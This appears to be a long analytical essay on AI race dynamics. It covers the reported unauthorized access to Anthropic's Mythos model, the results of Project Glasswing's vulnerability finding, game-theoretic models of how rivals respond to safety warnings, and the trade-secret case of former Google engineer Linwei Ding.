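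Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the company had found no evidence that the access reached beyond that vendor or affected its own core systems. The forum's members collect information about unreleased models and described their motive as curiosity. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they stuck to simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention.

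These people could question Mythos and read its answers, but they didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could in principle shut them out. A competitor with the same access could have tested the model or collected its answers as training material, though there is no public evidence that one did. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random forum could get in, China must have done so already, but that is a guess. His better argument is that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access to Mythos, and each organisation that Anthropic added made a leak more likely.

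The Mercor breach also shows that rivals and intruders want different information. Mercor now faces several class actions over the exposure of personal information, which is how most people would have understood the damage. Routine details about a customer's systems would teach another developer almost nothing about AI, so it is easy to overlook that they might help someone break in.

### OpenAI's response

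OpenAI announced a cybersecurity model on 14 April, a week after Anthropic's warning. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse fewer legitimate security requests. The company also expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified security professionals. Two days later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI named the first organisations taking part and argued that advanced tools should reach defenders broadly, with more access for those who had earned more trust.

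The timing looks like a reaction, and Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, called GPT-5.4-Cyber OpenAI's answer to Mythos. But he also noted that OpenAI had launched the programme in February, before the draft leaked. OpenAI presented the model as preparation for more capable models it expected over the next few months. Such models take a long time to train, so OpenAI had probably started on at least some of them before Anthropic said anything.

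OpenAI may have planned the April launch all along, or it may have brought the launch forward because of the warning or the draft, which had appeared 12 days before the warning and contained much the same information. Distinguishing between these explanations would require OpenAI's schedule from before 26 March, which it has never published. In the Navier–Stokes case, the company volunteered that a rumour had prompted its attempt. No competitor has said anything similar about Mythos, so Ding uses a formal model to work out when a warning ought to make a rival speed up.

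Even proof that OpenAI had brought its release forward would not show that anyone was worse off. Adapting a model it already had would not have advanced its research much, and thousands of defenders not on Anthropic's list would have received a useful tool sooner. An earlier training run would be more worrying, and even harder to detect from outside.

About two weeks after the announcement, Sam Altman publicly dismissed Anthropic's promotion of Mythos as "fear-based marketing", a remark that Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports. He may have seen more salesmanship than danger in the warning, and so perhaps no reason to hurry, but the head of a company worried about falling behind might well have said the same thing. The charge could also be correct without the warning being false, since a developer can win customers by frightening people with a real danger. Whether the danger was real is easier to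 judge from what defenders found.

### What defenders have gained so far

On 22 May, Anthropic's first *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

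Mozilla's figure of 271 is more informative than the headline figure of 10,000 because it counts repairs and because Mozilla had already tried the previous model on the same browser. It is also hard to reconcile with Schneier's claim that Mythos was not better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute also gave his claim little support, reporting that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

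Outsiders can check only part of the rest. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) observes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix flaws in their own products, and those repairs never appear in Anthropic's public figures. The figures do cover Anthropic's work on open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of these findings, and Coopersmith (2026) copied its first totals in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

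| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects receiving reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The top row counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude flagged, before anyone has checked it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. They had not reviewed the other five-sixths, and the 94.2% includes duplicates and bugs that a project is unlikely to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

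Critics put the benefit much lower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, and only 15 of them since September. The number comes from a ledger in which Anthropic tracks individual findings, and KIberblick explains that the dashboard's 629 also includes fixes that the ledger doesn't mark as such. The choice of count changes the trend as well. In September the same critic, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that the dashboard showed 421 patches, so by that measure maintainers had added 208 in two months. (VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as KIberblick also mentions, and has an interest in the subject.)

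VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if the warning had led defenders to fix flaws before anyone attacked them.

The complaint about maintainers' time is harder to answer. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that, of the 34 Stenberg had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of what it finds. Among the findings for which Garrity could compare ratings in September, Claude had marked 91.5%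 as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic as early as May to slow down.

Anthropic agrees that people are the bottleneck. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published in October, said that Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates, and offered free scans to projects that signed up. Delay makes the programme less valuable because other people find the same bugs and because the head start runs out. Garrity counted 18 bugs that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's October post also said that language models could now find more than 85% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, slightly above Mythos's score in April. By Anthropic's own count, maintainers had yet to patch nearly 4,500 of the flaws it had reported by November.

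The 629 patches and a much safer Firefox are still real gains, despite the time lost to false alarms. But they may not have depended on a public announcement. Anthropic reported the bugs privately, and it could have offered Mythos to its partners under confidentiality agreements without publishing any scores. A confidential channel like this would have reached defenders without informing rivals.

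By 7 April, though, the leak had already revealed the model's existence, and a secret shared with more than 50 organisations would have been hard to keep. A private approach would also have left uninvited organisations without a warning. Anthropic says that Glasswing prompted many other organisations to search their own code with models already on sale, and that its customers used one of these, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of these organisations would have done this anyway. The warning had to tell them that the danger was urgent, but it didn't need to include the olympiad score.

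## Models of how rivals respond to news of a lead

Public records can't show whether the Mythos warning hurried OpenAI, but several groups of researchers have used mathematical models to work out how a rival should respond when it learns that another developer may be ahead. They reach different answers, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much luck a race involves and what the rival learns.

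### A race that the best team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) made an early case that competing AI teams could become more dangerous if they knew more about each other's abilities.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the highest score wins. The winner then builds a working AI with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team gets 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

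Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing on its own. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Bitter rivals, skill matters a lot (*e* = 1, *µ* = 2) | Milder rivals, skill matters little (*e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5) |
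|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The result for bitter rivals comes from what happens in a close race. Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the follower has to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore has no reason to cut corners if

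*s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s*, which simplifies to *s ≤ Δ ÷ e*.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ *e*, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. This is the most safety it can choose without tempting the follower to try to overtake it. If its lead is big enough, it chooses complete safety. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams are level, neither takes any precautions.

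A team that knows only its own capability can't tell whether the race is close. It takes big risks only if it is weak, because a strong team expects to win anyway. The winner is therefore reckless only if both teams are weak, which is fairly unlikely when capabilities vary a lot. The teams are more likely to be close in capability, since two strong teams can also be close.

Even in this model, it isn't always better for rivals to know less about each other. When they are less hostile and vary less in skill, public knowledge of each team's capability is safer than private knowledge. Most teams are then weak enough to take big risks if they have to guess how capable their rivals are, whereas a leader that can see a clear gap has room to be careful, and the follower has less to lose by letting the leader win.

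Total ignorance is the safest case in both columns, but companies that constantly test their own models can't practically choose it. For a developer deciding what to publish, the useful comparison is between private and public knowledge.

### Adding luck

A research team with fewer resources sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built this into a similar model of two states racing for a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI. Each state's performance *k* is again its capability minus its safety level, but a better performance now only improves its chances:

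*probability that i wins = exp(m·kᵢ) ÷ [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)]*

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the result is a coin toss, and as *m* grows the state with the better performance becomes almost certain to win. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 77% at *m* = 6 and 98% at *m* = 20. A state's expected payoff, with enmity now written as *η*, is

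*sᵢ × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × P(j wins)*.

The effect of luck on behaviour is clearest when two states know they are exactly level. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by *m*/4 times that amount, and winning instead of losing is worth *ηs* to it. The cut also makes disaster more likely if that state wins, which happens half the time. The gain equals the loss when *mηs*/4 = 1/2, so the safety level *s* is 2/(*mη*), capped at 1, which is complete safety. With an enmity of 0.9, both states are completely safe at *m* = 2, but their safety falls to 0.37 at *m* = 6 and 0.11 at *m* = 20.

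Under public knowledge, therefore, states that discover they are close cut corners, while states that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind no longer hopes to win by taking risks. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains so little that even close rivals stay careful, and the calming effect on distant rivals outweighs the added risk between close ones. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, private knowledge is more dangerous below *m* = 6 and public knowledge is more dangerous above it.

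Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with two Cold War races. In October 1957 the Soviet Union revealed a slight lead in satellites by launching Sputnik, and the United States, which had let its own programme fall behind schedule, hurried a satellite into orbit within four months. In the race to build long-range missiles, by contrast, accurate information might have prevented a rush. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. These cases show that the model's mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test it. The missile race is also an awkward example of secrecy, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been boasting about an arsenal he didn't have.

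Applying this to AI requires judging how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while nobody knows which approach will work and high once a technology is mainly an improvement on an existing one. In a plain-language summary of the research, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager noted that leading AI laboratories regularly published their capabilities and still invested in safety, as the model would predict if the path ahead were still uncertain. Progress has since become more predictable in some respects. For example, o1's steady gains with more computing power suggest that extra effort now produces a lead more reliably. But a company that comes second can still sell its model, so commercial enmity may be well below 0.9. In the same summary, the researchers caution against trusting any one model of a race too much, including their own.

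Emery-Xu and colleagues also changed who can cause the disaster. In their basic model only the winner can, but every frontier developer, even one that is behind, tests and sells powerful models. When winner and loser contribute equally to the danger, each bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. At an enmity of 0.9, this reduces safety by up to 45% if neither side knows its capability, and they found the same tendency when capabilities are private or public.

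Real people may not respond to a race as these calculations assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a simplified race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. They had predicted beforehand that players facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%, but found no significant difference.

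The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The experiment supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, but it can't show whether secrecy would help, because it didn't compare players who could see their opponent's position with players who couldn't.

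### A warning as news of progress

In these race models, rivals either know each other's capabilities or don't. In Ding's model, one developer can choose whether to reveal information, which concerns a danger rather than a test score.

Laboratory A has just finished a safety evaluation. It knows whether the evaluation produced hazard evidence, meaning verifiable proof that its model has a dangerous capability. It also knows whether it is advanced, meaning that it has reached a technical milestone but its rival, laboratory B, still has a chance to catch up. If A has hazard evidence, it can issue a public warning, which proves the danger but does not directly reveal A's progress. Issuing a warning requires work, such as arranging independent checks and removing details that would help attackers, and the amount of work varies from case to case. B sees whether A has issued a warning and then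 either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates.

In Ding's worked example, 20% of projects produce hazard evidence. Of those, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of the rest, so a hazard warning also suggests that the project is advanced.

Accelerating is worth *v*_H to B if A is advanced and a smaller amount, *v*_L, if it isn't, because there is more to gain by catching up with a strong leader. It costs B an amount *c* in any case, plus *h* if the danger is real, since haste is then more likely to end in an accident. Once B has seen a warning, it knows the danger is real. If it believes that A is advanced with probability *m* (a belief now, not decisiveness), its expected gain from accelerating is

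*m·v_H + (1 − m)·v_L − c − h*.

Setting this to zero gives the lowest belief at which accelerating pays:

*u = (c + h − v_L) ÷ (v_H − v_L)*

In the example, *v*_H is 10, *v*_L is 0, and *c* and *h* are both 3, so *u* is 0.6. B accelerates only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that A is advanced. Without news, accelerating would lose it 1.4 on average.

If every developer with hazard evidence published it, B would put the chance at 70% and always accelerate. But developers can stay silent, and advanced ones have more reason to.

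### Why advanced developers stay silent more often

In Ding's model, A gains *b* by reporting, including safer software and any outside reward. If B accelerates, A loses *K*, which is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for any other, because an advanced laboratory's lead is more valuable. If B accelerates after a fraction *x* of warnings, A reports whenever its reporting cost is no more than *b − Kx*. In the example, *b* is 4 and reporting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 12.

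B can't accelerate after every warning. If it did, an advanced laboratory would report only when its cost was below 1, while any other laboratory would report when its cost was below 3. The chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory would then be 44%, too low to make accelerating worthwhile. B can't ignore every warning either, because both kinds of laboratory would then report equally often, and the chance would return to 70%, high enough to make accelerating worthwhile.

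The balance lies where B's belief after a warning is exactly 60%, so that it gains nothing by changing its behaviour. That happens when

*0.7(4 − 3x) ÷ [0.7(4 − 3x) + 0.3(4 − x)] = 0.6*,

which gives *x* = 0.6061. A warning therefore triggers acceleration 60.61% of the time. Advanced laboratories report 18.18% of their dangerous findings and the others report 28.28%. A laboratory with a reporting cost of 3 warns the public if it is not advanced and stays silent if it is, although the evidence of danger is identical.

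Ding's model has B decide at random whether to speed up, which may seem odd for a company. Ding also works through a version in which A doesn't know how hard it is for B to speed up, which depends on things like B's spare computing power. Each rival then makes a definite choice that looks random only from outside, and the main results keep the same direction.

Leaders' reluctance to reveal progress extends beyond safety warnings. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can discourage companies from disclosing intermediate breakthroughs. In Ding's model, silence does harm beyond slowing science because defenders don't hear about the danger.

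### When a reward for warning backfires

If too many developers stay silent, paying them to report seems an obvious remedy. The subsidy could be money, legal protection or simply good publicity. Ding estimates what happens to accidents by assuming that a warning cuts the probability of an industry-wide accident by 3 percentage points, because defenders respond, and that acceleration adds 4 points when the danger is real. Averaged over all projects, the change in accident risk is

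*probability of a warning × (4x − 3)* percentage points.

A warning therefore does more good than harm on average if it triggers acceleration less than 75% of the time. But a higher return to reporting also raises *x*. It leads more advanced laboratories to report, which would make warnings a stronger sign of progress, so B accelerates more often until enough of those laboratories stop reporting. In the example, *x* is the return to reporting divided by 6.6, up to 100%.

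| Subsidy | Total return to reporting | Projects that issue a warning | Warnings that trigger acceleration | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.8% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.475 | 2.6% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 4.2% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 4.95 | 5.3% | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 7.7% | 100% | +0.077 |

A modest subsidy roughly doubles the safety benefit. A subsidy of 4.2 eliminates it, and anything larger makes accidents more likely than if nobody could issue a warning. The overall accident risk in the example is 3.6%, and these changes are small by comparison, mostly because few projects produce a warning.

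An official checking whether the subsidy worked could easily miss the problem, because there would be more warnings, all of them would be true, and the proportion from advanced laboratories would stay at 60% up to the point where B always accelerates. To find it, the official would have to look at what rivals did after each warning.

With no subsidy, a voluntary warning always reduces accident risk in this model. A would suffer from an industry-wide accident too, so it accepts the cost of reporting and the loss of part of its lead only if the warning prevents more danger than it provokes. This is why Sam Altman's charge that Anthropic's Mythos warning was marketing matters for safety as well as for manners. If a developer gains customers by issuing a warning, its willingness to do so is no longer good evidence that the warning makes accidents less likely. (It doesn't follow that the warning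 does harm. In the table, some outside reward is better than none.)

When the return to reporting is very low, developers may all stay silent if they expect rivals to treat any warning as proof of great progress. Their silence then leaves that expectation uncorrected. Ding argues that this outcome is fragile, because a laboratory with little progress to hide would have the most to gain by issuing a warning first.

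### What a confidential channel changes

Suppose A could report only through a confidential channel that reached every defender and never leaked. B would learn nothing, so it would keep to its schedule. Each kind of laboratory in the example would report a third of its dangerous findings, more than either kind reports publicly.

Ding's more realistic case keeps public warnings and adds a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders. A confidential report cuts accident risk by 2 points, compared with 3 for a public warning, and returns 3.75 to the developer, compared with 4. An advanced laboratory therefore gains only 0.25 by going public, and loses 3 if B accelerates. It will go public only if the chance of acceleration is no more than 0.25 ÷ 3, or 8.33%. If B accelerated more often than that, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, so only the other laboratories would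 issue public warnings, and B would have no reason to accelerate.

The chance that a public warning triggers acceleration therefore falls from 60.61% to 8.33%. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the confidential channel, and the rest still warn the public. Because reporting now harms a laboratory less, the proportion of dangerous findings that advanced laboratories report, publicly or confidentially, rises from 18.18% to 31.25%. Across all projects, the probability that B accelerates drops from about 2.6% to 0.4%, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points.

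Much of the benefit comes from having the option to report confidentially, which protects even laboratories that don't use it. The option also solves the subsidy problem if both channels carry the same reward, because raising the reward then doesn't make going public more attractive than reporting confidentially, and B has no reason to accelerate more often. The calculation assumes that the confidential channel never leaks, which is hard to take for granted after the unauthorised access to Mythos.

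Keeping rivals uninformed may also make it harder for companies to slow down together, a drawback that Ding's model leaves out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable model gets ahead of that research. Each company may be willing to keep to the pace of safety research if it knows that going faster would set off a race. But if companies use their models internally for a while before releasing them, one can speed up without the other noticing. For example, if safety research advances at half of full speed and models stay internal for six months, a company that secretly develops at full speed would have a lead worth three months of full-speed work by the time its rival found out.

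At low risk, the companies race however long this delay is. At intermediate risk, mutual restraint can last only if the delay is short enough, and at very high risk it can last even if the delay is long. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a more extreme version, in which companies have such poor information about each other that both may keep racing until disaster is certain. Better information doesn't guarantee restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies may race even when the delay is short if each expects the other to.

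Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator could track each company's internal progress to shorten the delay. This works only if the rival learns enough to notice that the other company has sped up, whereas Ding's confidential channel protects a developer because its rival learns nothing. Which arrangement is safer depends on what the rival would do with the news. Companies trying to hold each other to a slower pace need to know about each other's progress, but without such an understanding, a rival may use the same knowledge to decide when to hurry.

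### How much depends on the assumptions

Ding invented the numbers in the example, and the results are sensitive to them. If the danger adds 4 to B's cost of accelerating instead of 3, with everything else unchanged, the threshold *u* rises to 0.7 and public warnings never trigger acceleration. If the danger adds only 2, the threshold falls to 0.5 and 89% of warnings trigger acceleration. Nobody has measured this cost for a real AI company, so the 60.61% figure is not a forecast.

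The model also includes only one rival. In a market with several rivals, a company might speed up because it expects the others to, even if the warning alone wouldn't have persuaded it. Or it might hold back because too many others are already competing for the same customers.

A more basic assumption is that B can still catch up. If A's lead were too big to close, news of it would discourage B, and A might want to advertise its progress. Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* finds that a firm has reason to reveal a breakthrough only if its rival has not already revealed one and research is costly. Some empirical evidence of deterrence comes from the drug industry. Zhang's *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) finds that when a competitor announced an early-stage clinical trial in the same area of medicine, companies invested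 less if the competitor was strong and more if it was weak.

Ding assumes the opposite response, that B has more reason to accelerate when A is advanced. That assumption probably fits AI better for now, since DeepSeek matched o1 in four months and OpenAI responded to the Navier–Stokes rumour by starting work. This could change if one developer gained a lead that rivals could no longer close with money and chips.

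The warning in the model contains no test scores, whereas Anthropic's did. Ding does not work out this case, but the example can be adapted by assuming that every public warning also reveals whether A is advanced, that the return to reporting is 4, and that there is no confidential channel. B would then accelerate after a warning only if A was advanced, and would always do so in that case. Advanced laboratories would report only 8.3% of their dangerous findings, less than half as many as before, while the others would report 33.3%, because B would not accelerate in response. Accident risk would fall by 0.048 percentage points, about twice as much as with warnings that don't reveal whether A is advanced.

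Publishing scores is therefore not always worse for safety, even in a model built around the danger of alerting rivals. But in that model, the developers with the most advanced systems do not publish, and defenders may need their warnings most. Anthropic published its scores anyway. If the model is right, Anthropic must have expected little acceleration, seen some other benefit in publishing, or had little left to protect after the draft leaked.

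### What data would test the predictions

Public warnings alone can't show whether advanced developers stay silent more often, because they leave out the silent cases. An oversight body would need confidential records of every dangerous finding, including unpublished ones, and a measure of how advanced each project was. In Ding's example, advanced laboratories produce 70% of all dangerous findings but only 60% of public warnings. Detecting a gap of that size would require many findings.

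A law requiring developers to publish every dangerous finding could provide another test. A report would no longer be a sign that its developer had little to lose, so B would accelerate after every report instead of 61% of them. Researchers could compare rivals' behaviour before and after the law took effect, though developers might also run fewer dangerous-capability tests if they had to publish the results.

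Either test requires a way to recognise acceleration. Ding suggests comparing a rival's actions on computing power and releases with the schedule it had before the warning. The researcher would also have to separate new capability research from wider access to defensive tools, because counting a release like GPT-5.4-Cyber as acceleration would make warnings seem more dangerous than they are. Testing the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues would instead require a record of how often the developer that was ahead some months before a milestone also reached it first. That would give at least a rough idea of how decisive the race is.

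Drug companies register their trials publicly, so researchers can measure how competition affects whether they report the results. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* reports that after regulators approved a competitor's drug, a company became 13% less likely to report its own trial results. Competition evidently affects what companies disclose, although a drug company worried about a competitor's finished product is in a somewhat different position from an AI developer protecting a lead.

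A US law passed in 2007 required drug companies to publish detailed trial results. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, found that companies then suspended more of their existing projects and started fewer new ones, mainly because they had learned from each other's failures. The race models leave out this effect. AI developers rarely publish the methods that didn't work. If they did, rivals might save money by abandoning those methods, or find a working one sooner. Finding out which would require records of what the rivals did next.

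## The Linwei Ding case: stolen files on Google's AI infrastructure

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took detailed information that the company meant to keep secret, whereas the race models cover news that reaches a rival through an announcement, a warning or a rumour. (Haotian Ding, who devised the model of safety warnings, is a different person.) Over about a year, Linwei Ding copied some 14,000 pages of internal documents, and he later told investors in Beijing that he could rebuild Google's AI supercomputing platform in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August the judge acquitted him of espionage, leaving only the theft convictions.

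### What Ding copied

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. A modern model is too large for one chip, so engineers split the work among thousands of chips that have to exchange results quickly. A program called the cluster management system assigns this work, and the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) calls it the "brain" of Google's supercomputers.

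The files covered three kinds of hardware and the software for each: the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs; the systems Google builds around the graphics processing units (GPUs) it buys from Nvidia; and a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* counts 1,255 documents. Prosecutors identified 105 of them, totaling more than 2,000 pages, as trade secrets, meaning valuable business information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

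The files contained algorithmic insights into building and running the computers that train models. None of the indictment's seven categories of secrets consisted of model weights or instructions for training a particular model.

Ding pasted text and screenshots into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details the company's monitoring software used to spot suspicious transfers, such as a document's author and original folder. According to The Wire China's coverage of the trial, the software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day.

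### What he offered investors

Ding made the first uploads on 21 May 2022, the same month he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. In June, Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. When Yuan asked him in August to brief the company's engineers on Google's internal document library, Ding postponed the briefing until his return to China. He added that confidentiality rules covered the documents but not the knowledge of someone who had left the job. He was partly right, since engineers can take their general skills to a new employer, but he was already copying the documents too.

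In April 2023 a consultancy arranged for the two men to meet with three large investment firms. The men were seeking $5 million to $8 million, but none of the firms invested. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, wanted more detail on how the system would work before judging whether the plan was feasible. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), prosecutors told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked technical questions.

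Ding left Rongshu that month and by the end of May had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop a cluster management system. He then won a place at MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator. Prosecutors said he got in by filming himself explaining Google's technology as if it were his own product. They also said he set up an email account in the name of a Google vice president to give himself a reference.

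On 20 November Ding gave a MiraclePlus company 7% of Zhisuan in return for investment, and four days later he presented the start-up at the incubator's conference in Beijing. On one slide he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. The following week he circulated a Zhisuan document that said of Google's platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

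### How Google found out

In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 more files. When an investigator called him, Ding said he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted all copies of Google's confidential information. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and the investigator closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, but his intern was scanning his badge at the California office at his request. Google's system for spotting employees who appeared to be in two places at once failed to flag the mismatch.

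Later that month he downloaded the files to his own computer and resigned, with a one-way ticket to Beijing booked for 7 January. Around 29 December, someone told Google about his presentation at the conference. The company locked his laptop, searched his records, found the uploads and contacted the FBI, which searched his home the day before his flight.

Publicity exposed Ding after the monitoring had failed. He needed investors, so he had to advertise what he could build, and the advertisement reached his employer. A thief working for a buyer who had already agreed to pay would have had no reason to go on stage, and Google might never have found out. (The RAND team that studied algorithmic insights has proposed defences against insiders of this kind.)

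### The two offences

US law treats stealing a trade secret for a business and stealing one for a foreign state as separate crimes. Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of each crime, one per category of documents.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the thief must mean to benefit | Anyone other than the owner, economically | A foreign government, a body it controls or its agent (knowing that the theft will benefit one is enough) |
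| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know it will happen | No such requirement |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
| Outcome for Ding | Convictions stand; he is appealing | Acquittal by the judge |

For either offence, the prosecution has to prove that the information was a trade secret. Ding's lawyers argued that it was not. They said that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that patents had already made some of the content public. According to the indictment, Google limited access to staff whose work required it. The jury sided with the prosecution. Sharing know-how widely inside a company helps engineers do their work, but it also makes theft easier and helps a defendant argue that the information was not a trade secret.

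Copying the secrets without permission and with the necessary intent is enough for either offence, even if the thief never uses them or passes them on. In 2025 the judge, Vince Chhabria, also ruled that economic espionage doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, as Courthouse News reported. He let the espionage counts go to trial, although he called it "dubious" that Ding had been trying to benefit China rather than himself (Law360, *USA v. Ding*, 2024).

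### Why the espionage convictions fell

The jury took about three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. On 29 June 2026, Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). He deferred his decision on the espionage counts.

The timing of the evidence was a problem for those counts. The thefts that prosecutors put to the jury ended in April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies began that September. That autumn he met a state-owned company in Shanghai and officials at a government-backed industrial zone in Chongqing, and he later applied to a government talent programme. Prosecutors argued that he could have had such partnerships in mind from the beginning. At a hearing in June, Chhabria called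 it a "real stretch" to find this proved beyond reasonable doubt.

Prosecutors also pointed to the download in December 2023, when Ding did have these contacts. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer said the prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences.

On 20 August, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven economic espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes a passage in which Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets.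 Chhabria wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

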